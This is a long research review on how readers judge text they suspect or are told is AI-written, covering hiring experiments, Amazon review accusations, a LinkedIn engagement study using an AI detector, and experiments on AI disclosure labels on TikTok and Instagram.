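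Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, examined how much suspicion of AI use might hurt a person's chances of being hired. Across three experiments, 940 participants read press releases attributed to fictional freelance writers. Humans had written all of them, but the researchers edited half by hand to sound more like AI, using the cues that Jakesch and colleagues had found to be misleading. For example, "Meet friendly villagers" became "Encounter affable villagers". Participants said whether they thought AI was involved, rated the writing, and gave their likelihood of hiring the freelancer from 0 to 100.

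The more strongly participants suspected AI, the lower they rated the work. Their average likelihood of hiring the freelancer was around 75 when they were sure a person had written the text and about 40 when they were sure AI had. All of the suspicion was mistaken, so it lowered freelancers' ratings unfairly.

The 35-point gap probably overstates the effect of suspicion, because the researchers did not assign suspicion at random. Participants who found a press release stilted may have rated it lower for that reason and also suspected AI wrote it. Zhu and Molnar controlled which participants heard that a chatbot might be involved, and found a penalty about a fifth as large as the one for outright disclosure. But their participants thought AI use was unlikely, and readers who are nearly certain of it would presumably react much more strongly.

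### Accusations in book reviews

Researchers raised the subject of AI in these experiments, but Amazon reviewers sometimes raise it unprompted. Dibia (2026) studied how they do so in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, published in September. He collected 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 bestselling books in eight categories, from gardening to computer security, favouring the reviews that other customers had voted most helpful. He had an AI model score how prominently each review alleged that AI had written the book, telling it to ignore books that were merely about AI. He checked 50 by hand and agreed with the model on 49.

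The model flagged 38 reviews (4.4%), two of which contained no accusation, leaving 36. Most categories had few flagged reviews, but 13 of the 37 critical reviews of books about generative AI were flagged, and all 13 were about three titles.

Eight of the 36 accusers based their claim mainly on the prose style, seven on shallow content and four on poor writing. Another seven gave no evidence. Some had firmer grounds. Four pointed to visible AI output, such as odd pictures in a colouring book, and three doubted that the author existed. The remaining three cited factual errors or a departure from the author's usual style.

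A book's subject also affects how readily people blame AI for its faults. Reviewers suspected AI in 13.0% of reviews that complained strongly about shallow content when the book was about AI or machine learning, compared with 4.4% when it was about gardening, history or self-help. AI is an obvious explanation for readers of a shallow book about chatbots. They may also be right more often, since self-published books drew more suspicion and publishers' editors may keep out some AI text. Dibia could not tell which books contained AI text.

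At least two of the accusations were certainly wrong, because the books were published before ChatGPT existed. One reviewer in 2024 claimed that AI had generated most of a 2018 book, and another in 2025 compared a 2019 book to text copied from ChatGPT. In these reviews, "AI-generated" is an insult for dull writing.

Accusations hardly showed up in the figures that most shoppers see. The most-accused book averaged 4.1 stars from 4,603 reviews, even though half of its 18 most prominent critical reviews alleged that AI had written it. Accused books also ranked no lower on the bestseller lists than others. This is weak evidence that suspicion does no harm, because Dibia sampled only bestsellers and would have missed any book that suspicion had kept off the lists.

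Of the reviewers who suspected AI, 68% gave one star, compared with 50% of other critics. As in the hiring experiments, suspicion may lower ratings, or people who hate a book may look for something to blame.

### Refusing to read

Reviews come from people who have at least opened the book, but some people stop reading as soon as they suspect AI. This reaction is now called "ai;dr", after "tl;dr" (too long; didn't read). In *AI;DR*, Furze (2026) traces the phrase to a joke on the social network Mastodon in September 2024. It caught on in February 2026, when a developer used it to dismiss the long public resignation letter of a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Two days later, a blog post with the phrase as its title reached the front page of the programmers' forum Hacker News. Its author saw no reason to read what "someone else couldn't be bothered to write".

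Readers who refuse to read a text because they suspect AI wrote it never consider its argument, so refusal harms the writer in a different way from a low rating. The experiments described so far mostly miss this because they pay participants to read to the end. Nobody has measured how many readers refuse, and one popular blog post is weak evidence that refusal is common.

Furze argues that the habit also punishes careful AI users. Someone may supply all the ideas, discard most of a model's suggestions and rewrite the rest, but a reader who stops at a few telltale words sees none of that work. As Furze notes, Wikipedia's editors keep a list of such signs and warn that none of them proves anything, because the models learned them all from human writing. Researchers who counted words in 15 million biomedical abstracts estimated that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of those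 from 2024, but they could not tell from the counts whether any particular abstract was among them.

### False accusations

Writers who use AI without saying so benefit if readers don't notice, and most of the evidence suggests readers won't. If readers do notice, the writers lose some trust. People who write without AI can also be accused of using it, even though they get none of the benefits.

How often they are accused depends on the reader's skill and on how much of the surrounding text is AI. For a rough estimate, the table applies the rates that Russell and colleagues measured to two settings from earlier. The Pew Research Center classed about 10% of web pages as AI-written or heavily AI-edited, and Pangram classed 41% of long LinkedIn posts as fully AI-generated.

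| Share of accusations that would be false | Non-users of AI | Frequent users |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of texts are AI | 89% | 28% |
| 41% of texts are AI | 57% | 6% |

The top-left figure assumes 1,000 pages, of which 100 are AI and 900 are human. A non-user would accuse 56.7% of the AI pages, about 57, and 51.7% of the human pages, about 465, so 465 of the 522 accusations would be false. The real numbers will be different, because the readers tested were looking for AI in a set that was half AI, and people reading for their own purposes accuse far fewer texts. A detector would also do better than an untrained guess. But the table shows why the same suspicious reader is more often wrong on the open web than on LinkedIn.

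Readers may also suspect some groups more often than others. In Kadoma and colleagues' experiments, participants suspected AI in 42.2% of cases when the freelancer appeared to be a man and 35.3% when the freelancer appeared to be a woman. They suspected freelancers with East Asian names and photos 42.0% of the time and white Americans 35.1%, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable once the researchers accounted for the style of the press release. The researchers found no reliable difference between Black and white freelancers. Participants treated all groups about equally at the same level of suspicion, so any disadvantage comes from being suspected more often.

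Writers have few good ways to avoid being suspected of using AI, and the evidence is mixed on whether leaving in a mistake helps. Hindi (2026), in *Does a typo prove you're human?*, describes "Did AI write that?" as a new online insult, and cites the researcher Nicole Ellison's earlier finding that people used to hold typos against a writer, for instance in online dating. The skilled readers in Russell and colleagues' study regarded small errors as human and perfect grammar as a sign of AI, but several of Dibia's Amazon reviewers cited bad grammar and poor editing as evidence that a machine had written the book.

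## Do the same authors get more or less engagement when they write with AI?

LinkedIn is a good place to study how readers respond to undisclosed AI text, because AI text is common there and rarely labelled. For a study that appeared in November 2026, Wu and colleagues collected 995,629 public LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words, which 420,288 authors had published between June 2025 and February 2026. To compare each author's posts with one another, they needed authors with at least two posts. After they removed duplicates, this left 559,149 posts by 106,968 authors.

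Posts with more AI writing got slightly more reactions and comments than the same author's other posts. The gap nearly disappears when comparing posts of similar length that use links equally often, and how much of it AI caused is uncertain.

### How the AI score works

The researchers scored every post with EditLens. Its developers had three AI models edit human texts from before the spread of chatbots, using a wide range of instructions such as "Make this more formal". They measured how much each edited version differed from the original and trained the detector to estimate that difference from the edited version alone, according to *EditLens*.

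The version that Wu and colleagues used has four classes, from human-written (0) to AI-generated (3), and gives a text a probability for each. The AI score is the average class, weighted by these probabilities and divided by 3:

score = (0·p₀ + 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃) / 3

For example, probabilities of 10%, 30%, 40% and 20% give a score of (0.3 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3, or about 0.57. A text that the detector considers equally likely to be all human or all AI scores 0.5, so a middle score can mean that the text was moderately edited or that the detector is uncertain.

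The LinkedIn scores averaged 0.504 with a standard deviation of 0.131, and half of them fell between 0.414 and 0.594. Wu and colleagues also scored 109,355 LinkedIn posts from 2012 to 2022, before ChatGPT. These averaged 0.390, and only 41.9% were classed as human-written. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) counts scores from 0.16 to 0.63 on a Llama-based EditLens model as AI-edited, and the pre-ChatGPT average falls within that range. Those cutoffs may not apply exactly here, because Wu and colleagues ran a compressed copy of the model.

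The detector does pick up something real, since recent posts scored well above the old ones, and an author's higher-scoring posts contained more of the habits that people associate with chatbots, such as em dashes and the word "delve". But the 90% accuracy that Wu and colleagues cite is for a version of EditLens about eight times as large. The small version got 85% or 86% on the same test, which used reviews, stories, news and educational pages of at least 75 words, not social media posts.

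### How big the difference is

To compare an author's posts, the researchers used a regression, an equation that estimates how one quantity varies with several others. It predicts a post's engagement from how far its AI score lies above or below the author's own average, allowing for the author's usual engagement and number of followers and for the month and weekday. In symbols,

log(1 + yᵢₜ) = β·(Aᵢₜ − Āᵢ) + θ·Āᵢ + γ·Fᵢ + αᵢ + τ + δ + εᵢₜ

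Here yᵢₜ is the number of reactions and comments on post t by author i, Aᵢₜ is the post's AI score and Āᵢ is the author's average score. Fᵢ is the author's followers, αᵢ is the author's usual level of engagement, τ and δ are for the month and weekday, and εᵢₜ is everything else. The median post had 76 reactions and comments but the average was 373, so we take the logarithm to keep a few viral posts from dominating the result. Adding 1 keeps posts with no reactions or comments in the data.

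The key number is β, which reflects only differences among posts by the same author, because θ accounts for differences between heavy and light AI users. Authors whose posts all have the same score contribute nothing to β, however popular those authors are.

Wu and colleagues estimated β at 0.152 (standard error 0.013), so a post that scored 0.1 higher got about 1.5% more engagement. The number of comments rose by 1.9%.

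| Difference in AI score | Extra engagement | Extra reactions and comments on a median post |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5% | About 1 |
| 0.131 (one standard deviation) | 2.0% | 1 or 2 |
| 0.24 (from the average pre-ChatGPT post to the 0.63 cutoff for AI-generated text) | 3.7% | About 3 |
| 1 (the whole scale) | 16% | About 12 |

The median post has five comments, so a difference of one standard deviation means roughly one extra comment every eight posts, which few authors would notice. The last row is an extrapolation, since most scores lie in the middle of the scale.

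These figures probably understate the difference in engagement associated with real AI use, because random detector errors shrink such differences. The errors shrink differences within authors more than differences across authors, because an author's posts tend to resemble one another, so noise makes up more of the variation between them.

### Why comparing different authors gives another answer

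Pooling the posts of all authors gives a very different result. The table shows how engagement changed with a 0.1 higher AI score in three comparisons from the same data.

| Comparison | Reactions | Comments | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One author's posts with each other | +1.5% | +1.9% | +1.5% |
| All posts, allowing for followers and date | −0.6% | +10.0% | +0.9% |
| Authors with a higher average score against other authors | −3.5% | +13.5% | −1.4% |

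People who use AI heavily get fewer reactions but many more comments than others. Both gaps are weak evidence about the effect of AI, because heavy users differ in other ways. Wu and colleagues compared the fifth of authors with the highest average AI scores with the fifth with the lowest. The high scorers wrote about politics in 1.6% of their posts, against 5.9% for the low scorers, and about jobs and employment in 18.9%, against 12.3%. They also asked readers to comment in 3.4% of their posts, more than three times the rate of the low scorers.

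Some of the extra comments may be automated. LinkedIn blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comments every day, according to Fortune (2026), but the comment counts include any that get through. Authors who automate their posts might also trade automated comments, though nobody has shown this.

The result across authors changes sign between defensible sets of adjustments. With no adjustments, a 0.1 higher score goes with 1.2% less engagement. Adjusting for followers and date changes this to 0.9% more, and adding length, sentiment, links, hashtags and topic changes it to 2.6% less. Follower counts were missing for 63% of posts, so even the basic adjustment for audience size is rough. The within-author figure is steadier, staying between 1.5% and 1.7% when the researchers removed the most popular posts, kept only the posts whose topics they could classify confidently, or left in the duplicates.

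### Length, links and requests for comments

Wu and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis to see whether any of ten features might explain the small gain: the number of words, links, hashtags, emoji and bulleted lines; positive or negative tone; a question at the end; and requests to comment, share or follow.

For each feature, the method multiplies how much the feature changes as the AI score rises by how much engagement changes with the feature when the AI score and the other nine features stay the same. For length, this is 0.291 × 0.31, or about 0.09, which is about 60% of the total of 0.152.

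| Features | Share of the engagement gain | Share of the comment gain |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 59.9% | 44.9% |
| Links | 34.0% | 25.6% |
| Requests and closing questions | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Hashtags, emoji and bulleted lines | −3.2% | −0.6% |
| Tone | −3.1% | −1.4% |
| All ten | 92.4% | 72.4% |

A post that scored 0.1 higher was 3.0% longer and 11.9% less likely to contain a link. Both differences favoured AI-assisted posts, since doubling a post's length was associated with 24% more engagement and including a link with 17% less. The negative shares are for features that worked against AI-assisted posts, such as their slightly less positive tone, since positive posts got more engagement.

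When the analysis held all ten features constant, a 0.1 higher score was associated with 0.1% more engagement, which is indistinguishable from zero. Comments were still about 0.5% higher.

Requests for engagement explain little of the gain. Posts with a phrase such as "comment below" got about 60% more comments, either because the request works or because it appears on posts that would draw comments anyway. But only 3.1% of posts contained one, and a 0.1 higher AI score raised that share by about a tenth of a percentage point. Nearly all of the explained gain comes from length and links, although Wu and colleagues feature requests for engagement prominently in their summary.

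### Whether to hold length constant

Whether the near-zero remainder means that AI makes no difference to a post's success depends on why AI-assisted posts are longer.

Suppose an author's 80-word posts get 60 reactions and comments, and their 160-word posts get 75. If AI expands the author's short drafts into long posts, then AI is responsible for the extra 15. Holding length constant would hide this effect, because long AI posts would get the same engagement as long human posts.

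Now suppose that the author writes long posts only for big announcements and happens to use AI for them. The announcements would have got 75 responses without AI. In the plain comparison, 15 of those responses wrongly appear to be an effect of AI, and holding length constant correctly removes them. The data are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowledge of how people write, or an experiment.

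AI-assisted posts probably contain fewer links because of the kind of post they are, more than because of anything the model did. People who share an article link to it because it is the point of the post, and they have less need of a chatbot to introduce it. Controlling for links alone leaves an engagement gain of 1.0% for each 0.1 increase in the AI score. Controlling for length alone leaves 0.9%, and controlling for both leaves 0.3%. If AI lengthens posts but has little effect on links, the 1.0% estimate is the most sensible of the three, because it controls only for links.

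Holding features constant can also reveal an effect. Across authors, a score 0.1 higher was associated with 0.9% more engagement, but with 2.4% less once the researchers controlled for the ten features. Heavy AI users wrote longer posts with fewer links, which offset the lower engagement their posts got at any given length. Readers may like these posts less than the unadjusted figure suggests, although the comparison also reflects other differences between heavy and light users.

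### Authors whose AI use rose or fell

Wu and colleagues also followed 44,936 authors with at least four posts. They split the time between each author's first and last post in half and compared the author's average AI score and engagement across the two halves. The median author had seven posts over 123 days. Older posts have had longer to collect reactions, so the researchers first adjusted engagement for the week of publication.

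| Change from first to second half | AI score rose by 0.1 or more | Changed by less than 0.02 | Fell by 0.1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 6,616 | 9,460 | 6,314 |
| Engagement per post | +5.6% | +1.9% | −6.4% |
| Comments per post | +7.9% | +1.2% | −10.7% |
| Words per post | +6.8% | +1.3% | −4.1% |
| Number of posts | +10.7% | −5.7% | +4.5% |

Across all 44,936 authors, a rise of 0.1 in the AI score went with 3.8% more engagement per post, or 2.4% more after the researchers controlled for changes in length, tone and number of posts. They did not control for links here, although links explained a third of the gain in the comparison of single posts.

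Much of the change in these authors' scores may be chance, although the researchers describe it as authors increasing or decreasing their AI use. Among authors whose scores rose, the average went from 0.412 to 0.579. Among those whose scores fell, it went from 0.580 to 0.414. The two groups are almost the same size, and their averages nearly swapped. If authors had been steadily taking up AI, many more scores should have risen than fallen.

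A rough calculation points the same way. If authors never changed their habits, but their posts varied around their own averages as widely as posts do in the whole sample, chance alone would produce differences between the two halves. With three or four posts in each half, the difference between an author's two averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.131 × √(2 ÷ 3.5) ≈ 0.10, compared with the 0.105 observed. One author's posts should vary less than posts in general, so some of the changes are probably real. But for many of these authors, a "rise in AI use" may mean that two high-scoring posts fell in the second half, in which case the result largely repeats the comparison of single posts.

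Authors whose scores rose gained an extra 3.7% compared with authors whose scores barely changed, but this gap shrank to an unreliable 0.9% when the researchers included authors with only two or three posts. Authors whose scores fell lost between 8% and 10% in every version of the analysis.

Wu and colleagues also conclude that AI use goes with higher productivity. Authors whose scores rose posted 10.7% more often, but those whose scores fell posted 4.5% more often too. Only those with stable scores posted less often. This pattern would be unexpected if AI simply let people write more.

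### What else could explain the gain

The study is observational, and Wu and colleagues say it cannot show cause and effect. They suggest that authors who care more about going viral may use AI to improve their posts. The method also cannot rule out that an author saves AI for important announcements. People might instead use AI for routine posts and write the personal ones themselves, in which case the comparison would make AI look worse than it is.

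The detector may also be unreliable. It classed 6.56% of the pre-ChatGPT posts as AI-generated, compared with 23.16% of the recent ones. If it still mislabels human posts at the earlier rate, up to 28% of the recent posts it classed as AI-generated are mistakes (6.56 ÷ 23.16 ≈ 0.28). The mislabelled posts may be mostly polished ones, which readers may like whoever wrote them.

Running the same regression on the older posts could settle this if their reaction counts were available. It should give a β near zero, because no author had a chatbot in 2019. If higher-scoring posts already got more engagement then, the score would be measuring a style that readers like. Wu and colleagues compared only the two periods' scores, so the question remains open.

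Language adds a smaller distortion. Brazil had the highest average detector score, 0.589, against 0.492 for the United States. But among the 118 Brazilian authors who also posted in English, the English posts averaged 0.483, slightly below the American figure. English posts also scored lower than the overall average in Germany, Italy, France and the Netherlands. The detector may give some languages higher scores regardless of who wrote the text. Authors who switch languages also switch audiences, so this could affect comparisons between posts by the same author too.

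The sampling method favours popular posts. The researchers started from a random sample and then retrieved posts that those authors had published, commented on or reacted to. Posts that nobody noticed were less likely to be included, and only 1.2% of the sampled posts had no reactions or comments. If AI mainly helps posts that would otherwise get no response, or if it produces many posts that get none, this sample would largely miss the effect.

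The biggest gap in the data is that they don't include how many people saw each post. If LinkedIn's ranking algorithm shows longer posts without links to more people, AI-assisted posts will collect more reactions even if each viewer likes them no better. That hardly matters to an author who only wants more reactions, but it makes it hard to tell from reaction counts whether readers penalise AI text.

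LinkedIn's algorithm has also changed since the data ended in February 2026. LinkedIn added a "seems like AI slop" button that July, and Gillham (2026) notes in *LinkedIn AI Content Study* that the company says it now gives less distribution to generic, repetitive posts that look AI-generated. LinkedIn's product chief reported a 40% fall in views for such posts, which would far outweigh a 2% gain. The fall presumably affects only posts that LinkedIn considers slop, a narrower group than posts with high AI scores.

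The data didn't break reactions down by type, so hostile responses also count as engagement. The study does show that undisclosed AI use raised too little suspicion to outweigh the posts' advantages. This fits the earlier experiments, in which people rarely wondered whether a message came from a chatbot.

### Company figures that point both ways

Marketers more often see figures from companies with something to sell. Originality.ai, which sells an AI detector, published a comparison in January 2026 that classed 53.7% of 3,368 long LinkedIn posts from 2025 as likely written by AI. PPC Land gives the average engagement for each industry.

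| Industry | Likely AI posts | Human posts |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and inspiration | 2,635 | 1,504 |
| Technology and AI | 302 | 282 |
| Finance and business | 127 | 118 |
| Wellness and personal development | 252 | 325 |
| Career and talent | 224 | 332 |
| Government and public affairs | 5,145 | 8,524 |
| Healthcare and medicine | 116 | 208 |
| Marketing and branding | 207 | 771 |
| Innovation and strategy | 143 | 708 |

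Human posts got more engagement than AI posts in six of these nine industries, some by a wide margin. PPC Land understates the margins. It reports that human posts on innovation got 80% higher engagement than AI posts, but they got nearly five times as much (708 versus 143), which means the AI posts got 80% less.

The gaps are too large to be the effect of AI. The posts came from only 99 influential profiles, about nine per industry, and Originality.ai apparently did not match AI posts with human posts by the same person. In government and public affairs, one very popular official who writes without AI could determine the result. The share of AI posts also varied from 24% in government to 100% in architecture and design, leaving no human posts for comparison there.

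In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied a detector to 1.17 million posts on the blogging site Medium from January 2022 to October 2024. Posts classed as human got more likes and comments on average. But authors with no more than 1,000 followers used AI most, with an average of 54% of their posts classed as AI-generated. Authors with few followers tend to get few likes whether or not they use AI, so the lower engagement of AI posts could come entirely from who posted them.

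Buffer, which sells software for scheduling social media posts, reached the opposite conclusion about its own product. In October 2024, it analysed 1.2 million posts that users had created with or without its AI Assistant (Buffer, 2024). It roughly matched accounts by keeping only the 15,000 users who had posted both kinds and taking each user's median engagement rate for each kind. The typical rate was 5.87% with the assistant and 4.82% without it, which is 22% higher in relative terms. On LinkedIn, the rates were 6.85% and 6.22%, a relative difference of about 10%. On Threads, Meta's rival to X, the rate with the assistant was double the rate without it.

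Unlike studies that rely on a detector, Buffer knew for certain when someone had used its AI assistant. But it could not tell when someone had pasted in text from ChatGPT, and it would have counted that text as human. It also did not adjust for a post's date, topic or length. Users may have discovered the assistant when their engagement was growing anyway, and it isn't clear whether the figures for single platforms compare the same people.

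Buffer's explanation is that the assistant helps people post more often, which gives them more chances of a post that does very well. But posting more often doesn't change the engagement rate of the typical post, so it cannot explain these numbers.

The two companies' results conflict less than they seem to, because Originality.ai compared different people, and those who write without AI may have larger audiences. Buffer compared the same people's posts with and without AI and found a modest gain on LinkedIn, as Wu and colleagues did. Each company also published the result that suits its business, so independent evidence would be useful even where the method is sound.

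### Experiments that assign the AI help

The surest way to find out whether AI causes the difference is to choose at random who uses it. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025) did this with 680 Americans on a discussion site built for the study to resemble Reddit. Groups of five discussed three topics for ten minutes each: cats versus dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income.

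Some groups had no AI. The others had one of four tools, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One was a chatbot in a sidebar, and another wrote ready-made replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral. A third suggested ways to start a conversation, and the fourth gave feedback on drafts. The researchers did not tell readers whether a comment came from AI.

All four tools led people to write longer comments, averaging 28.6 words with the chatbot compared with 18.8 without AI. Every tool also increased the number of "dislike" reactions. Participants with the chatbot or the conversation starters rated the discussion as less informative and lower in quality. Participants with any tool except the ready-made replies gave lower ratings to the answers their comments received. Only the conversation starters made a comment reliably more likely to get a reply.

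Engagement doesn't always mean approval. In the LinkedIn data, longer posts got more reactions, but LinkedIn has no dislike button, so a reader who finds a post bloated can scroll past without affecting the reaction count. On Møller and colleagues' site, such a reader could click "dislike", and more readers did.

Several features of the experiment limit how well its results generalise. Participants were strangers in a ten-minute chat, while LinkedIn readers often know the author. Nobody disclosed AI use, but participants in the AI groups had a tool on their own screen and could easily guess that others had one too. On average they thought 38% to 44% of the others were using AI, compared with 14% in the groups without it. That suspicion may have lowered their ratings as much as the text itself did. In the chatbot groups, only 13% to 16% of comments overlapped directly with what the AI had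 written, so readers were mostly judging text that people had reworked or written themselves.

In *AI in Writing*, an entry in a registry of economics experiments, August (2026) describes a trial now under way in which the researcher himself will publish 468 posts on LinkedIn and X. A random schedule decides whether he writes each post without AI, drafts it and has AI suggest improvements, or gives AI a list of points and publishes its draft almost unchanged. Followers don't learn how each post was written until the study ends.

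The design deals with the main weaknesses of the LinkedIn study. The author knows how much AI went into each post, so he doesn't have to rely on a detector that could make mistakes. The schedule determines which posts use AI, so he can't save it for the posts he cares about, and it also balances the topics. He measures likes, comments and shares as a proportion of the people who saw the post, 72 hours after publishing it. He measures total views separately, which should help to show whether AI changes a post's reach or readers' reactions to it.

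It has weaknesses too. The results will describe one man's followers, and he knows which posts are which, so he may try harder on some than others. The registration is also puzzling. It is dated February 2026 and includes a plan to set a random schedule before the first post, but it lists September 2025 as the start of the intervention.

The main problem is that the trial is too small to detect the effect it is likely to find. August assumes that 3% of viewers respond to a typical post and calculates that the trial can detect a difference of 0.8 percentage points between two ways of writing, about a quarter of that rate. The largest effect that the LinkedIn data could suggest, for a post that goes from the bottom of the AI scale to the top, is 16%, or about half a percentage point. By the same calculation, detecting that would take roughly 1,200 posts. Detecting the more realistic gain of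 3.7%, from a typical human score to the cutoff for AI-generated text, would take more than 20,000. No single author could produce that many, so a platform or a scheduling company like Buffer would have to assign AI help at random across many accounts.

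## Do AI labels reduce likes, comments and shares?

AI labels seem to reduce engagement. On LinkedIn, undisclosed AI writing did not reduce engagement overall, and Wu and colleagues found a small gain. The strongest evidence on labels comes from TikTok, where Carney, Riveros and Tully studied what happened when the platform began requiring creators to disclose AI content. Their finished paper, in the *Journal of Consumer Research* (2026), combines that analysis with eight experiments. The posts were mostly videos and images, so the results apply to text only indirectly.

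### TikTok before and after the disclosure rule

Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, a summary for marketers, describes data on 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts. Posts with an AI disclosure got 7% to 8% fewer likes and about 7% less combined engagement, which includes comments and shares.

The before-and-after comparison that Carney and colleagues made can isolate the label's effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. AI videos averaged 800 likes before the rule and 768 after it, while other videos rose from 1,000 to 1,040. After the rule, AI videos got 26% fewer likes than other videos, but most of that gap existed before anyone saw a label. Likes on AI videos fell by only 4%, but that figure doesn't account for the growth in likes on other videos. If AI videos had also grown by 4%, they would have reached 832 likes. The estimate of the label's effect is the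 7.7% drop from 832 to 768.

Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* describes the 7% to 8% as the gap between posts with a disclosure and comparable posts without one. The posts may not have been comparable, because creators decided which ones to label. They may have labelled mainly videos where the AI was too obvious to hide. TikTok may also have shown labelled videos to fewer people. Experiments avoid both problems, since the researchers decide who sees a label and every participant sees the post.

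### Effort and the bond with a creator

Like the TikTok analysis, the eight preregistered experiments by Carney and colleagues showed that disclosure reduces engagement. The researchers concluded that people were not reacting to doubts about quality, wariness of artificial content or a general dislike of AI.

They attribute the loss to a weaker parasocial connection, the one-sided emotional bond a follower feels with a creator who doesn't know the follower exists. Someone who watches the same home baker every evening may feel they know her, and may like a new video partly to support her, as they would a friend. If a label suggests that software did the work, the follower learns less about her from the video and has less reason to respond. Science Says reports that people thought creators who disclosed AI use had put in 15.6% less effort, and felt 14.5% less connected to them.

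One disclosure named Photoshop's Neural Filters, a set of AI tools for editing images, while the usual label mentioned only AI. With the more specific label, participants saw more effort in the work and the loss of connection disappeared, according to Sherlock Communications. Science Says reports that the engagement penalty also disappeared.

This is better evidence about the cause than Raj and colleagues' mediation analysis, because Carney and colleagues changed the disclosure and saw the reaction change. But naming Neural Filters changes more than perceived effort. A filter works on a picture that already exists, so viewers may have assumed that a person took the photo and AI only altered it. Some may not have thought of a Photoshop filter as AI. Either could shrink the penalty even if viewers didn't care about effort. The researchers say that perceived effort explains only part of the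 lost connection.

A strong bond between follower and creator could make an AI label either more or less harmful. A devoted follower has more connection to lose, but also knows from earlier posts how hard the creator works. Sherlock Communications cites research on brands in which AI disclosure had weaker negative effects on existing followers than on people with no prior relationship. Followers of an individual creator may react differently, since they have a particular person in mind.

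### What the TikTok result says about text

Science Says lists the formats in the study as video, video with audio, single images and images with text. *TikTok AI disclosure policy* (Rodrigue, 2026) describes TikTok's rule as applying to realistic-looking videos, images and audio, so a caption written by ChatGPT apparently wouldn't need a label. The TikTok figures therefore include no estimate for text and don't show how labelling would affect engagement with a LinkedIn post or a newsletter.

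The explanation generalises better than the exact figure. If people like posts partly because they feel attached to whoever made them, a label should reduce likes more on a personal essay than on a list of spreadsheet tips. This fits Zhu and Molnar's finding that readers thought much less of the sender of a thank-you note when told that a chatbot had written it.

The effect may differ in size for text, though. It could be smaller because a label on a realistic video may mean that the scene never happened, whereas a label on an essay concerns only the wording, and the facts and opinions may still be the writer's own. Video creators also often appear in person, so replacing them with a synthetic face removes more of what followers came for. But the effect could also be larger, because most of what a reader gets from an essayist is the wording, and a label makes readers doubt that the essayist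 wrote it.

The direct evidence on sharing text comes from *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, in which people read arguments for policy proposals with an AI label, a human label or no label. The labels had no significant effect on people's intention to share the message, although 94.6% of those who saw a label believed it. Carney and colleagues' explanation would predict this result, since few readers feel attached to the anonymous writer of a policy argument. We would also expect this result if labels matter less on text.

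### How much AI, what kind of post, and when readers find out

In *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* (2026), Freya Seeger, Michael Wessel and Christiane Lehrer tested how the penalty depends on the post and on the wording of the label. They ran two online experiments, with 325 and 371 people recruited on Prolific. Participants viewed Instagram profiles with images that the researchers had labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Some profiles were emotional, such as a travel influencer sharing a sunset, and others were rational, such as one explaining a product's features.

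Both AI labels reduced people's emotional engagement with the posts and their willingness to like or share them. Sørensen reports the drops in emotional engagement in percentage points, relative to posts labelled as human-created.

| Label | Emotional posts | Rational posts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enhanced | −24 | −13 |
| AI-generated | −46 | −27 |

The drop was about half as large under the "AI-enhanced" label as under "AI-generated" for both kinds of post, and a little over half as large for rational posts as for emotional ones under both labels. Researchers normally measure feelings on rating scales, not in percentage points, so the order of the four numbers is more informative than their exact sizes. Because the numbers measure feelings, they can't be compared with the 7% to 8% fall in TikTok likes.

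Raj and colleagues found no such discount for stories credited to a person using AI. The wording may explain the difference. "AI-enhanced" implies that a person made something and AI then improved it, while "written using an AI model" could mean the person only typed a one-sentence prompt. Pictures may also matter, since people have long accepted retouched photographs.

The second experiment used only emotional posts and varied when people learned about the AI. Showing the "AI-enhanced" label after the post instead of with it reduced the penalty by about 13 points. If the penalty for showing the label with the post was the same as in the first experiment, about 11 points remained. Delaying the label made no difference for fully AI-generated posts.

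A late label helped other posts but not the AI-generated ones, so it doesn't seem that people simply form an opinion of a post and mostly keep it. Wessel suggested to Sørensen that people who discover late that a machine made the whole post feel deceived, which cancels the benefit of a good first impression. That is plausible, though the timing result alone can't confirm it.

The comparison posts carried a "human-created" label, which ordinary Instagram posts lack. If Zhang and Gosline are right that people mainly reward the human label, much of the 46-point gap may come from that label raising the comparison posts' results, and a creator choosing between an AI label and no label should expect a smaller loss.

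### Experiments in which engagement did not change

*That's another doom I haven't thought about*, a paper from the CHI 2025 conference on human-computer interaction, compared ten designs for AI labels on social media posts. All ten led participants to believe that AI had generated or edited the content, and the design affected how much they trusted the label. But the labels did not significantly change how likely participants were to like, comment on or share the posts, according to Sherlock Communications, which puts the sample at 911 people.

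Other work has distinguished labels that describe how a post was made from labels that warn it could mislead. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises this work, which found that a label saying only that AI was involved had little effect on people's intention to engage, and that warnings of harm did more to discourage them from sharing misinformation. A plain "AI-generated" label may seem like a technical detail to many people.

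Advertising gives a similar result. The research company MediaScience compared unlabelled video ads with versions that had a text label during the first three seconds, the next three seconds or the whole ad, or an icon throughout. TV Technology's *Study* reports no significant difference in how much people liked the ad or which brand they chose. Most viewers have no bond with whoever made a commercial, so a label has little connection to weaken.

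Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes an experiment with nearly 500 people in which disclosure raised engagement with short videos but lowered their perceived quality. One likely reason for the higher engagement is curiosity, which may fade as labels become common.

None of these null results rules out a loss as small as TikTok's. If people rate their likelihood of liking a post from 1 to 7, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.8, a 7% fall is 0.21 points. An experiment in which half of 911 participants saw a label, half did not and each rated one post would detect that fall only about four times in ten. Differences between label designs are even harder to detect when the labelled group is split among ten of them. A platform study with a million posts can detect much smaller differences. A 46-point loss like the one Seeger and colleagues reported would be hard to miss,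 so the null results do count against penalties that large, at least for posts where people have no strong feelings about the creator.

### Saying you would like a post and liking it

Most of these experiments asked people what they would do. Their answers can differ from real behaviour in both directions.

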